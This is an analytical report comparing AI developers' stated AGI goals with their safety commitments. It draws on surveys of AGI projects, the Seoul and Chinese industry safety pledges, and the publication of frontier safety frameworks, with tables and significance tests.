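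Amodei avoids the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called AGI "an imprecise term that has gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype" (quoted in *Comments on "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei*). He defines powerful AI as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing, and he repeated this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Most definitions of AGI are less demanding and require only the abilities of an ordinary or well-educated person.

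Dario Amodei objects to the vagueness and hype of the term "AGI", while Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, considers the concept outdated. She says it was once useful but that AI has already surpassed it "by some definitions", with coding as her clearest example, according to Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026). Neither objection implies that Anthropic is aiming for anything less capable than AGI.

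A separate question is whether Anthropic is trying to build powerful AI or merely expects it to arrive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. In the leaked transcript, Liang describes a very similar plan, in which each DeepSeek model helps build the next, and calls it the fastest route to AGI. The two companies seem to be pursuing much the same thing, though only DeepSeek uses the term AGI.

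Anthropic also tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This warning suggests that the company expects to build more than ordinary software.

Anthropic is therefore hard to classify, because it does not explicitly declare AGI as its goal but describes a system that would qualify as AGI. Schuett and colleagues counted it as a company with AGI as its stated goal, and many readers would agree. The classification matters because Anthropic earned the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), so any comparison of safety records should show the results with Anthropic in each group.

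### Mistral: rejecting the idea

The French company Mistral trains general-purpose models, but its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, rejects the idea of AGI. In 2024 he told the New York Times that his fellow executives had a "very religious" fascination with it (Fortune, 2024). Lifeboat Foundation's *Mistral CEO Says AI Companies Are Trying to Build God* quotes him from the same interview as saying that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God" and that, as a strong atheist, he therefore did not believe in AGI.

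In a January 2026 interview quoted by Global Advisors, he raised a more recent, practical objection. He argued that businesses are complex systems whose problems cannot be solved with "a single abstraction like AGI", but he accepted AGI as a "north star" for someone who wants to keep improving a system. This is milder than his position in 2024, when he dismissed the idea entirely, but he still doesn't present AGI as something Mistral is building.

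A company that considers AGI a fantasy has little reason to prepare for its dangers, but one that just finds AGI an unhelpful way to think about business software could still worry that its models might help someone build a weapon. Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them, according to the Future of Life Institute. Because Mistral neither aims to build AGI nor fears these risks, we can't tell from its safety record whether the goal or the fear leads to stronger safety commitments.

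### Teams named after AGI

Amazon has had a group called AGI since 2023, and the group develops the company's own general-purpose models. But Amazon still defines itself by its service to customers, and it narrowly misses being counted here as having adopted AGI as its goal. A slightly looser rule would count it as the fourth established company to do so.

It is unclear whether Samsung, ByteDance and Google should count as companies that say they are building AGI. In 2024 Samsung's semiconductor business set up an AGI Computing Lab to design chips. A company can sell chips for AGI without trying to build it, so the lab's name is weak evidence of Samsung's own goal. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has a research team called Seed that describes its work as a search for general intelligence, but ByteDance's own mission is about creativity. Like Google DeepMind, Seed trains its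 parent company's main models. However, DeepMind was an independent company with its own mission before Google bought it, whereas ByteDance created Seed inside an existing business.

### What AGI means in China

The usual Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Tongyong* means "general" or "in common use", so the phrase can refer either to AI that matches people across most tasks or to AI with many uses. Some observers argue that Chinese companies and officials often mean the latter. Official usage gives this view some support. Beijing's city government issued measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng* in 2023 that concentrated on computing power, training data, large models and practical applications, which a city might want even if it didn't expect machines to match people.

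DeepSeek clearly means more by AGI than a versatile product, though other Chinese companies that declare AGI as their goal may be promising little more than that if the broader meaning is the usual one. In the transcript, Liang says that AI can go beyond existing human knowledge, and compares this to a move in the board game Go that DeepMind's AlphaGo program played and no human had played before. He expects AGI to arrive gradually, with no critical point, but thinks progress could speed up as AI accelerates AI research. He thinks today's models can't learn continually, a limitation Altman also found in GPT-5. Liang expects AI to eventually move into robots and hopes it will then design the next robot.

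Liang's idea of AGI is thus at least as ambitious as OpenAI's, although he talks much less about danger. He may not be typical, since ChinaTalk describes him as "a genuinely unusual character among China's tech elite", more committed to his own vision than to commercial trends. MiniMax, a Chinese start-up that presents AGI as something for everyone to use, may be closer to the broader meaning. A Chinese company's use of the term therefore needs to be backed by a description of the machine it intends to build. Without one, we can be less confident that Chinese start-ups other than DeepSeek have declared AGI as their goal than that OpenAI or xAI have.

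### The classification

Sixteen of the 26 placements below are provisional. They are based on how each company generally presents itself, not on a specific document or interview cited here, so a prospectus or an early interview with a founder could change them.

| Developer | Country | Classification | Reason | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | Founding mission | Says it will try to build AGI directly | 2018, OpenAI |
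| Google DeepMind | US (laboratory in UK) | Founding mission | Began in order to build general AI; its chair is still working toward AGI | 2026, Pichai and Hassabis |
| xAI | US | Founding mission | Musk founded it to build AGI | 2023, reported by Fortune |
| Safe Superintelligence | US | Founding mission | Names the goal in its company name | 2024, discussed by Siegler |
| DeepSeek | China | Founding mission | "Our destination is AGI" | 2024, quoted by The Star |
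| Magic | US | Founding mission | Aims to reach safe AGI by automating coding and research | Provisional |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | Founding mission | Presents AGI as its purpose | Provisional |
| Moonshot | China | Founding mission | Founder describes AGI as the aim | Provisional |
| MiniMax | China | Founding mission | Presents AGI as its aim, for everyone to use | Provisional |
| StepFun | China | Founding mission | Founder's technical plan ends in AGI | Provisional |
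| Meta | US | Adopted later | Zuckerberg committed it to "full general intelligence", then to superintelligence | 2025, quoted by Fortune |
| Microsoft | US | Adopted later | AI division works toward "humanist superintelligence" | 2025, quoted by Fortune |
| Alibaba | China | Adopted later | Chief executive named AGI, then superintelligence | Provisional |
| Anthropic | US | Ambiguous | Avoids "AGI" but describes a machine at least as capable | 2026, Anthropic and Amodei |
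| Amazon | US | Ambiguous | AGI group inside a company with another mission | Provisional |
| ByteDance | China | Ambiguous | Research team seeks general intelligence; company mission does not mention it | Provisional |
| Samsung | South Korea | Ambiguous | Chip laboratory named after AGI | Provisional |
| Mistral | France | Rejected | Chief executive does not believe in AGI | 2024, quoted by Lifeboat Foundation |
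| Nvidia | US | Absent | Chief executive discusses AGI, but not as the company's purpose | 2026, reported by Fortune |
| IBM | US | Absent | Sells AI for business; chief executive doubts that current methods lead to AGI | Provisional |
| Cohere | Canada | Absent | Sells AI for business; a co-founder doubts that current methods lead to AGI | Provisional |
| Tencent | China | Absent | Presents AI as part of its products and services | Provisional |
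| Baidu | China | Absent | Presents AI as part of its products and services | Provisional |
| NAVER | South Korea | Absent | Emphasizes AI for Korean users and national independence | Provisional |
| G42 | UAE | Absent | Emphasizes AI infrastructure and services | Provisional |
| TII | UAE | Absent | Government research institute with a broad technology mission | Provisional |

Whether a developer declares AGI as its goal is closely tied to its country. Seven of the 11 American developers and six of the nine Chinese ones do, but none of the six from France, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates does. If the developers that declare the goal make stronger safety commitments, the laws and politics of their countries could explain part of the difference.

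The type of company matters just as much. Of the 13 developers that began as start-ups to develop advanced AI, ten declare AGI as their goal (all but Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere), compared with three of the other 13. A start-up may need an ambitious mission to attract investors and researchers, while Tencent or IBM can point to its existing business. Start-ups also have fewer lawyers and compliance staff, which could affect how many safety policies they publish, regardless of their goal.

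Comparing DeepSeek and Anthropic with their domestic competitors could help show whether safety commitments depend more on declaring AGI as a goal or on fearing the technology. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, openly names AGI as the goal and rarely mentions its dangers, while Anthropic's leaders avoid the term and warn of catastrophe. If naming the goal leads to stronger commitments, DeepSeek should have stronger ones than Chinese competitors that don't name it. If fear matters more, Anthropic should have stronger ones than American developers that name the goal more openly.

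## The 2017 and 2020 surveys of AGI projects

The earliest systematic data on how AGI projects treat safety come from two surveys by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which studies threats to civilization. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects. It reported that corporate projects tended to express the goal of benefiting humanity and were more likely to work on safety than academic projects, which tended to pursue knowledge. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) used a wider search and found 72 projects.

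In both years, fewer than half the projects publicly engaged with safety at all, and the differences between types of project were small enough to be due to chance. The surveys are also old, and only four of the 13 developers that declare AGI as their goal today had a project in the 2020 survey: OpenAI, DeepMind, Facebook (now Meta) and Microsoft.

### How the surveys found and rated projects

Earlier surveys of AGI research had compared technical designs. GCRI wanted information useful for policy. It took some of its questions, such as how many projects there were, from the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

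For the 2020 survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues searched the web, academic databases, and the AGI field's own journal and conference papers. They also searched Crunchbase, a directory of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, neither of which the 2017 survey had used. These two sources supplied 25 of the 39 projects new to the survey. A project counted as active in 2020 if it had shown any public sign of activity in the previous three years, so Uber's AI laboratory qualified even though Uber had already closed it.

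The projects ranged in size from the hobbies of single programmers to OpenAI, DeepMind and the Human Brain Project, a European neuroscience consortium with about $1 billion in funding. Fifty-three of the 72 were in the two smallest size classes, with roughly 15 or fewer full-time staff. The totals count each project once, whatever its size.

The survey gave each project one of four ratings for "engagement on safety":

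- Active: the project made dedicated efforts to address AGI safety.
- Moderate: it acknowledged safety issues but made no dedicated efforts.
- Dismissive: it argued that concerns about AGI safety were wrong or misguided.
- Unspecified: public sources did not contain enough information to decide.

Projects counted as active on safety if they worked on it, even if they also dismissed other people's concerns. Susaro, a small company, was one of the 18 active projects. It promised "an unprecedented degree of safety" in its systems, though its leader had called a whole class of AGI disaster scenarios logically incoherent.

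The active rating covered very different amounts of work. GoodAI, a Czech company, reported having a dedicated safety team, and DeepMind was working with OpenAI on long-term safety research. Cognitive Science & Solutions, a small American company, received the same rating for describing its AI as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. Mauhn, a Belgian company that advertised a focus on ethics and safety, was rated only moderate. Facebook's project was also rated moderate, because Facebook had helped found an industry partnership that expressed concern about safety, though Fitzgerald and colleagues found no direct safety work by the project.

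A single document could also change a rating. The rating of Leabra, an academic project that models the brain, changed from unspecified in the first survey to active in the second because of a 2017 paper, missed in the first survey, that offered "some initial ideas" for making brain-like AGI safer. Fitzgerald and colleagues published the evidence for each rating, so readers can check these judgments.

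### What the projects did about safety

In 2020, 18 projects were active on safety, 12 were moderate and four were dismissive. Fitzgerald and colleagues could not identify a position for the other 38. If "engaged" means active or moderate, 30 of the 72 projects (42%) were engaged.

They also applied the 2020 rating rules to the projects from 2017, and added projects that the first survey had missed:

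| | Projects | Active | Moderate | Dismissive | Unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, as first surveyed | 45 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 26 |
| 2017, after the wider search | 70 | 16 | 11 | 4 | 39 |
| 2020 | 72 | 18 | 12 | 4 | 38 |

The last two rows are nearly identical, so very little changed in three years. The wider search had a larger effect. Only three of the 25 projects it added for 2017 were active on safety, which lowered the active share from 29% to 23%.

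Fitzgerald and colleagues considered the results "strongly suggestive of widespread neglect of safety", though they accepted that some projects might work on safety without saying so. A hobbyist with one web page may simply not have written about safety. The lack of a statement is stronger evidence of neglect at Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent, which were all rated unspecified even though they had the staff to publish safety work on AGI if they were doing any.

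The four dismissive projects differed in what they rejected. Jeff Hawkins, whose company Numenta bases its AI on the human brain, said he saw no threat to humanity from machine intelligence. Cerenaut, an Australian project, was also unworried about runaway machines, but it thought talk of distant catastrophes distracted people from the harm AI was already causing.

### Companies that would help humanity, academics who wanted to know

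Fitzgerald and colleagues described three clusters of projects. The first consisted of companies that said they wanted to benefit humanity and were engaged on safety, such as DeepMind and the San Francisco robotics company Vicarious. The second consisted of academic projects that pursued knowledge and showed no engagement with safety. These included ACT-R at Carnegie Mellon University and CLARION at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Both model human thought, and US military research agencies have supported both. The third cluster was mostly small companies with a variety of goals and no visible engagement with safety.

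If expecting AGI to transform the world makes people more cautious, projects with humanitarian goals should be more engaged on safety than those with intellectual goals.

Of the 20 projects whose only stated goals were humanitarian, 11 (55%) were engaged with safety, compared with four of the 11 (36%) whose only stated goals were intellectual. This small gap could easily be due to chance. If goals made no difference, we would expect about 9.7 of the 15 engaged projects to be in the humanitarian group, little more than one fewer than the actual 11. If the 15 were spread at random among all 31 projects, the humanitarian group would get 11 or more 27% of the time. It would get eight or fewer, which is at least as large a gap in the other direction, 19% of the time. Fisher's exact test adds these two probabilities, giving a p-value of about 0.46.

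With groups this small, only a very large difference would have been statistically significant. If four of the 11 intellectual projects were engaged, at least 16 of the 20 humanitarian ones would have had to be engaged for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

The gap also depends on counting moderate projects as engaged. The individual ratings allow a stricter comparison that counts only active ones:

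| Type of project | Projects | Active or moderate | Active only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only humanitarian goals | 20 | 11 (55%) | 7 (35%) |
| Only intellectual goals | 11 | 4 (36%) | 3 (27%) |
| Based only in companies | 42 | 19 (45%) | 9 (21%) |
| Based only in academic institutions | 13 | 5 (38%) | 4 (31%) |

On the stricter measure, the gap between humanitarian and intellectual projects shrinks from 19 percentage points to eight. The gap between companies and academic institutions reverses, because companies were more likely to acknowledge the safety problem while academic projects were more likely to have done some work on it. Neither difference is statistically meaningful, but the reversal undermines the claim that academics in particular neglected safety.

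Stated goals are also a poor guide to motives. Only three projects said they wanted to make a profit, although 45 were based at least partly in for-profit companies. Projects could be labelled humanitarian on the basis of very little. Graphen, an American company selling AI products to businesses, qualified by saying that it wanted to use AI to "make an impact in real life". A company can promise to benefit humanity and say it takes safety seriously on the same web page, for the same audience, so a link between the two statements may reflect how companies present themselves rather than how carefully they work.

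### No comparison with other developers

A more basic limitation is that the surveys included only projects that were pursuing AGI or doing work that GCRI thought could lead to it. They can show how these projects differed from each other, but not whether they were more careful than other AI developers.

By 2020, many companies and universities were working on deep learning, the technique behind today's large AI models, without claiming to be building AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that worked only on deep learning and related methods unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many of these projects to examine one by one, and they would have dominated the results. Leaving them out was reasonable for a census of AGI projects, but it removed the developers that would have been most useful for comparison with declared AGI projects.

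The six largest projects come closest to providing a comparison, because not all of them had AGI as a declared goal. DeepMind, OpenAI and Vicarious openly aimed to build AGI, and all three were active on safety. The others were the Human Brain Project, Blue Brain (which simulates the mouse brain) and Microsoft's AI research group (much of whose work had no specific connection to AGI). None of these three had an identifiable position on AGI safety. We would expect this split if the goal encouraged caution, but chance alone would divide six projects this neatly one time in ten. Two of the three projects without a position were academic neuroscience programs, which had less reason than an AI company to discuss the dangers of AGI, so Microsoft is the only close comparison.

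### AGI as a label in 2020

Fitzgerald and colleagues also listed 39 projects that used terms such as "AGI" or "superintelligence" but showed little or no sign of working on AGI. Most were small entries on Crunchbase or GitHub. They included a program that plays checkers, a tool for handling dates and times, and an investment platform whose website no longer worked. Some may have been doing AGI research out of public view. Others may have used the term to attract attention, including from search engines. This suggested to the survey team that AGI had become a valuable brand even for projects that weren't working on it.

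The survey did not rate these projects for safety. If it had counted them as AGI projects and found none engaged with safety, the share of engaged projects would have fallen from 42% to 27%, so the result depends considerably on which developers count as declaring AGI as their goal.

Several companies with far more money did not use the AGI label. Fitzgerald and colleagues looked carefully for AGI projects at seven large technology companies, including Alibaba, Amazon and Apple, and found none. Alibaba had five AI laboratories working on narrower problems such as speech, vision and city management, though this result is less certain because the team searched mainly in English. Amazon had an AI group in its cloud computing business and had donated computing resources to OpenAI, but it did not appear to be working on AGI itself.

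Alibaba has since declared AGI as its goal, and Amazon now has an AGI group. In 2020, a company of that size could do extensive AI research without mentioning AGI, so the companies that did mention it were probably more unusual, and perhaps more committed to the idea, than those that mention it now. Even a clear link between AGI goals and safety in the 2020 data might therefore not hold today.

GCRI publicized the second survey in its *January Newsletter* (2021) but does not appear to have produced a third, and no other group appears to have repeated it. The closest successor, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), surveyed opinions instead of projects. It found that staff at AGI companies agreed with proposed safety practices more, on average, than respondents from universities or civil society did. This resembles GCRI's finding that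 companies were more willing than academics to acknowledge safety issues, and it has the same weakness, since agreeing with a safety practice is much easier than adopting it.

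## Who signed safety pledges and who published a framework

GCRI's surveys could compare AGI projects only with each other. Since 2024, companies that declare AGI as their goal have signed the same safety pledges as companies that don't, so the two groups can be compared directly. Six of the 13 developers that declare AGI as their goal (46%) have published a safety framework, as have four of the nine that don't (44%). The difference between countries is large, because no Chinese developer appears to have published one.

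### What companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, on May 21, 2024, the opening day of an international AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen organizations signed. Their main promise was to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* commits signatories to assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. They will set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. They will describe how they plan to keep risks below the thresholds and what they will do if a model reaches one. If they cannot keep the risks below the thresholds,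 they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments make no exception for a company whose competitors continue development or deployment, but the Future of Life Institute reports that some signatories have since made their own pledges to pause depend on what competitors do.

Signatories also promised to assign staff and resources to this work and to tell the public how they were carrying it out. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the benefit to society justifies.

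The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them. They apply only to frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Few signatories had such a model in 2024. A company some way behind the leaders could therefore keep its promise easily, by publishing a framework that did not have to cover any of its models.

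### Who signed

The UK government presented the agreement as a world first because it included companies from the United States, China and the Middle East. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on February 7, 2025, just before the French summit, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025).

| Signatory | Country | Signed | AGI as stated goal | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
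| Google | US | 2024 | Declared | Yes |
| Meta | US | 2024 | Declared | Yes |
| Microsoft | US | 2024 | Declared | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2024 | Declared | Yes |
| xAI | US | 2024 | Declared | Yes |
| Z.ai (as Zhipu.ai) | China | 2024 | Declared | No |
| Magic | US | 2025 | Declared | Yes |
| MiniMax | China | 2025 | Declared | No |
| Amazon | US | 2024 | Ambiguous | Yes |
| Anthropic | US | 2024 | Ambiguous | Yes |
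| Samsung | South Korea | 2024 | Ambiguous | Only for AI that runs on devices |
| Cohere | Canada | 2024 | Absent | Yes |
| G42 | UAE | 2024 | Absent | Yes |
| IBM | US | 2024 | Absent | Only a summary of existing practices |
| NAVER | South Korea | 2024 | Absent | Yes |
| TII | UAE | 2024 | Absent | No |
| Nvidia | US | 2025 | Absent | Yes |
| Mistral | France | 2024 | Rejected | No |
| Inflection AI | US | 2024 | Not classified | No |
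| 01.AI | China | 2025 | Not classified | No |

There is now stronger evidence that Z.ai declares AGI as its goal. Turner's *Chinese Z.ai Challenges US Frontier Models* quotes Qinkai Zheng of Z.ai as saying in 2026 that "our mission is to obtain AGI".

Eight of the 13 developers that declare AGI as their goal signed a safety pledge (62%), compared with seven of the nine that don't (78%), a gap that chance could easily produce. Outside China, every developer signed except Safe Superintelligence, which declares AGI as its goal. We can therefore infer very little about a Western company from its signature, since Mistral, which rejects the idea of AGI, signed the same text as OpenAI.

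Two of the six Chinese declarers signed (Z.ai and MiniMax), but neither Tencent nor Baidu did. The creators of the commitments approached several Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed at the time, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, doesn't think the others were necessarily uninterested. Seven months later, many of them signed a Chinese pledge instead.

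### China's own pledge

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry group guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, released its safety commitments in December 2024. CAICT, a think tank under the same ministry, drafted them. An English text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) sets out six promises:

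1. Appoint a leader and a specialized team for AI safety, define risk baselines, and manage risks throughout development and use, including those of open-source releases.
2. Test models before each release or update, with experts trying to make them fail.
3. Protect training data, business secrets and users' privacy.
4. Secure the software and hardware that AI systems run on, and prepare for incidents.
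5. Disclose safety measures, and explain what each model can and cannot do.
6. Study the risks of frontier uses, such as AI agents and robots, and share the findings.

Seventeen companies signed at first, some under unfamiliar legal names. AGORA's translation lists DeepSeek as Beijing DeepQuest and MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu. ByteDance signed through a subsidiary, Volcano Engine.

| AGI as stated goal | First signers of the AIIA commitments |
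|---|---|
| Declared | Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai |
| Ambiguous | ByteDance |
| Absent | Baidu, Tencent |
| Not classified | 01.AI, 360, Ant Group, China Mobile, China Telecom, Fourth Paradigm, Huawei, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime |

Moonshot and StepFun, two start-ups founded to pursue AGI, are not on the list, nor were they among the five companies that joined by July 2025. Those five were Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE, which mostly make phones, network equipment or security software. The total was still 22 in January 2026, when CAICT published *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance.

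All nine non-declarers signed at least one of the Seoul and AIIA commitments, compared with ten of the 13 declarers. The three developers that signed neither, Safe Superintelligence, Moonshot and StepFun, all began with the goal of building AGI or superintelligence. With so few companies, the difference could be chance (p = 0.24), but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the goal made companies more eager to promise safety.

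Singer argues that the Chinese and international pledges are converging. Both cover red-teaming, transparency and internal safety teams, sometimes in identical language, and he thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. But he notes that the Seoul signatories agreed to set red lines and plan what to do if they reached them, while the Chinese signatories promised more on data, infrastructure and open-source models. Singer suggests that red lines might have seemed too restrictive while the Chinese government was trying to use AI to strengthen the economy.

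AIIA signatories did not promise to publish a framework, or to stop work on a model they could not make safe. DeepSeek and Alibaba have therefore broken no promise by not publishing a framework. Z.ai and MiniMax have not published one either, which breaks a promise they made.

### What the Chinese signatories disclosed

In July 2025, 18 of the companies disclosed how they were carrying out the AIIA commitments. CAICT reports that the disclosures contain 43 typical practices, including how companies organize their safety teams, set risk baselines, attack their own models and respond to emergencies.

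Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Chinese AI safety organization, describes the published results as brief, relatively generic summaries of what Chinese developers commonly do, with little detail about any individual company. Readers can't tell from them whether DeepSeek does more than Tencent, so the results can't show whether the AGI goal makes a difference.

The same month, CAICT and several research institutions released an updated text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. It keeps the first five promises, extends the sixth to the misuse of AI in high-risk settings, and adds a seventh on international cooperation. Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from this second round. A reader commented below the article that this claim was highly misleading, because the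 new text was a plan for future work that companies had not yet had a chance to sign, and because DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was implementing the original commitments.

DeepSeek's absence from the new framework is poor evidence that it had backed away from its promises. The framework's text, as reproduced by 汪 (2025) on the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the members of a national AI safety network, rather than individual companies, as those launching it. CAICT planned to work next on disclosure and testing with the companies that had signed safety pledges.

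### Does "safety" mean the same thing?

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the AIIA's English text often uses the two words together. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, argues that the convergence Singer describes is partly imagined because *anquan* also includes the political security of the Communist Party.

In March 2025, China's internet regulator released standards written with input from ten of the 17 companies that had signed the AIIA commitments. The standards require developers to test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 safety risks, and to update the questions at least monthly. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, are listed first. When China Media Project asked models from Z.ai and DeepSeek to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation programs, both gave stock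 answers about the government's work to protect traditional cultures.

An AIIA signature is weak evidence that a company tests for catastrophic risks, because a company could keep its promise to red-team its models by testing only for forbidden political content, and the disclosures don't identify who tests for what. However, the AIIA text doesn't mention political content, and its sixth promise covers "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents. Chinese officials and companies can also worry about both dissent and weapons, and Concordia AI reports that the head of CAICT warned in July 2025 that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

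### The EU code and the G7 reports

Two other schemes have attracted fewer companies. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process asks them to answer a long public questionnaire on how they manage risks. The Future of Life Institute recorded where the nine companies it grades stood in June 2026:

| Company | AGI as stated goal | EU code | G7 report |
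|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Declared | Signed | Filed |
| Google DeepMind | Declared | Signed | Filed |
| xAI | Declared | Signed safety and security chapter only | None |
| Meta | Declared | Declined | None |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Declared | No public position | None (not based in a G7 country) |
| Anthropic | Ambiguous | Signed | Filed |
| Mistral | Rejected | Signed | None |

Seven of the nine developers declare AGI as their goal and only Mistral clearly doesn't, so the table can't support a comparison between the two groups. Those seven range from OpenAI, which took part in both schemes, to Meta, which took part in neither. Mistral is a European company that must comply with the AI Act anyway, so its signature on the EU code may reflect its legal position more than concern about risk.

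### Who kept the promise to publish

The Midas Project (2025), which monitors AI companies, announced on February 19, 2025, soon after the French summit, that signatories had fallen short of their Seoul promises. Its spokesman Jimmy Pham warned against companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises while failing to follow through".

By the end of the year, more companies had kept the promise, bringing the total to 12 of the 20 signatories (60%), some of them late. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists published frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, NAVER, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR found none from 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, TII or Z.ai. It treats IBM and Samsung separately because IBM had only summarized its existing AI governance and Samsung's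 framework covers AI that runs on devices.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), published that December, reports that Z.ai told the institute it was working on a plan for existential risk. By June 2026, none of Z.ai, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published a framework. The counts below are as of June 2026 for the nine companies that the institute grades, and as of December 2025 for the rest. They would change slightly if a company such as Tencent or TII has published a framework since then.

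Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research laboratory, released the only Chinese framework of this kind in July 2025, having written it with Concordia AI. The framework sets red lines for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that copies itself, and the laboratory used it to assess 18 models. Chinese companies therefore had a domestic example to follow, but Elmgren and colleagues noted in October 2025 that no Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

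Companies with frameworks have kept revising them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, five of them from 2026. New laws in California and elsewhere now require large developers to publish frameworks, so later additions to the list will be weaker evidence of what companies do voluntarily.

Of the 26 developers classified by goal, 18 signed the Seoul commitments. Twelve of those 18 have published a framework, and none of the other eight has. Chance would very rarely produce a difference this large (p = 0.002). This doesn't prove that signing led companies to publish, since Anthropic had a framework eight months before the Seoul summit and companies willing to write one were probably more willing to sign. But most of the others published theirs after the summit, so the commitments' deadline may have had some effect.

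Publishing a framework also doesn't guarantee that it is good. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all 12 published frameworks and found that a company adopting the best practices of all the others would score 54%, three times the median.

### The comparison by stated goal

Leaving out the four ambiguous developers (Anthropic, Amazon, ByteDance and Samsung) gives this two-by-two table:

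| | Published a framework | Did not | Share that published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declares AGI as its goal | 6 (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Magic, Meta, Microsoft) | 7 (Safe Superintelligence, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Alibaba) | 46% |
| Does not | 4 (Nvidia, Cohere, NAVER, G42) | 5 (Mistral, IBM, TII, Tencent, Baidu) | 44% |

Ten of these 22 developers have published a framework, and six of the ten declare AGI as their goal. If publishing a framework were unrelated to that goal, we would expect 5.9. Six is the most likely result in that case, so Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 1.

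The goal could still have a moderate effect that this test missed. With four of the nine non-declarers publishing a framework, the p-value would have fallen below 0.05 only if at least 12 of the 13 declarers had published one.

The result also depends on which companies are compared:

| Comparison | Declarers that published | Non-declarers that published | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous developers left out | 6 of 13 (46%) | 4 of 9 (44%) | 1.00 |
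| All four ambiguous developers count as declarers | 8 of 17 (47%) | 4 of 9 (44%) | 1.00 |
| All four count as non-declarers | 6 of 13 (46%) | 6 of 13 (46%) | 1.00 |
| Only Anthropic added, as a declarer | 7 of 14 (50%) | 4 of 9 (44%) | 1.00 |
| Anthropic and Amazon count as declarers, ByteDance and Samsung as non-declarers | 8 of 15 (53%) | 4 of 11 (36%) | 0.45 |
| Chinese developers set aside | 6 of 7 (86%) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 0.56 |
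| Chinese developers set aside, Anthropic added as a declarer | 7 of 8 (88%) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 0.28 |
| Non-declarers drawn only from Seoul signatories | 6 of 13 (46%) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 1.00 |
| Both groups drawn only from Seoul signatories | 6 of 8 (75%) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 0.61 |

Recoding the ambiguous developers changes little, because two of the four have frameworks. Even the recoding most favorable to declarers (fifth row) gives a gap of 17 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

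Excluding the Chinese developers changes the result much more. None of them has published a framework, and they make up six of the 13 declarers but only two of the nine non-declarers, so they lower the declarers' publication rate more. Outside China, every declarer except Safe Superintelligence has published a framework, and the gap between declarers and non-declarers grows to 29 percentage points. With only 14 companies left, a gap of that size could still easily be due to chance.

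There is a reasonable case for comparing Chinese companies separately. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) points out that self-governance and public disclosure are less common in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulated advanced AI when the United States and Britain had no comparable rules for frontier models. This helps explain why DeepSeek and Alibaba never promised to publish a framework. It is a weaker excuse for Z.ai and MiniMax, which promised to publish one but did not. Excluding all Chinese companies also removes these two broken promises from the declarers' record, making it look better than it is.

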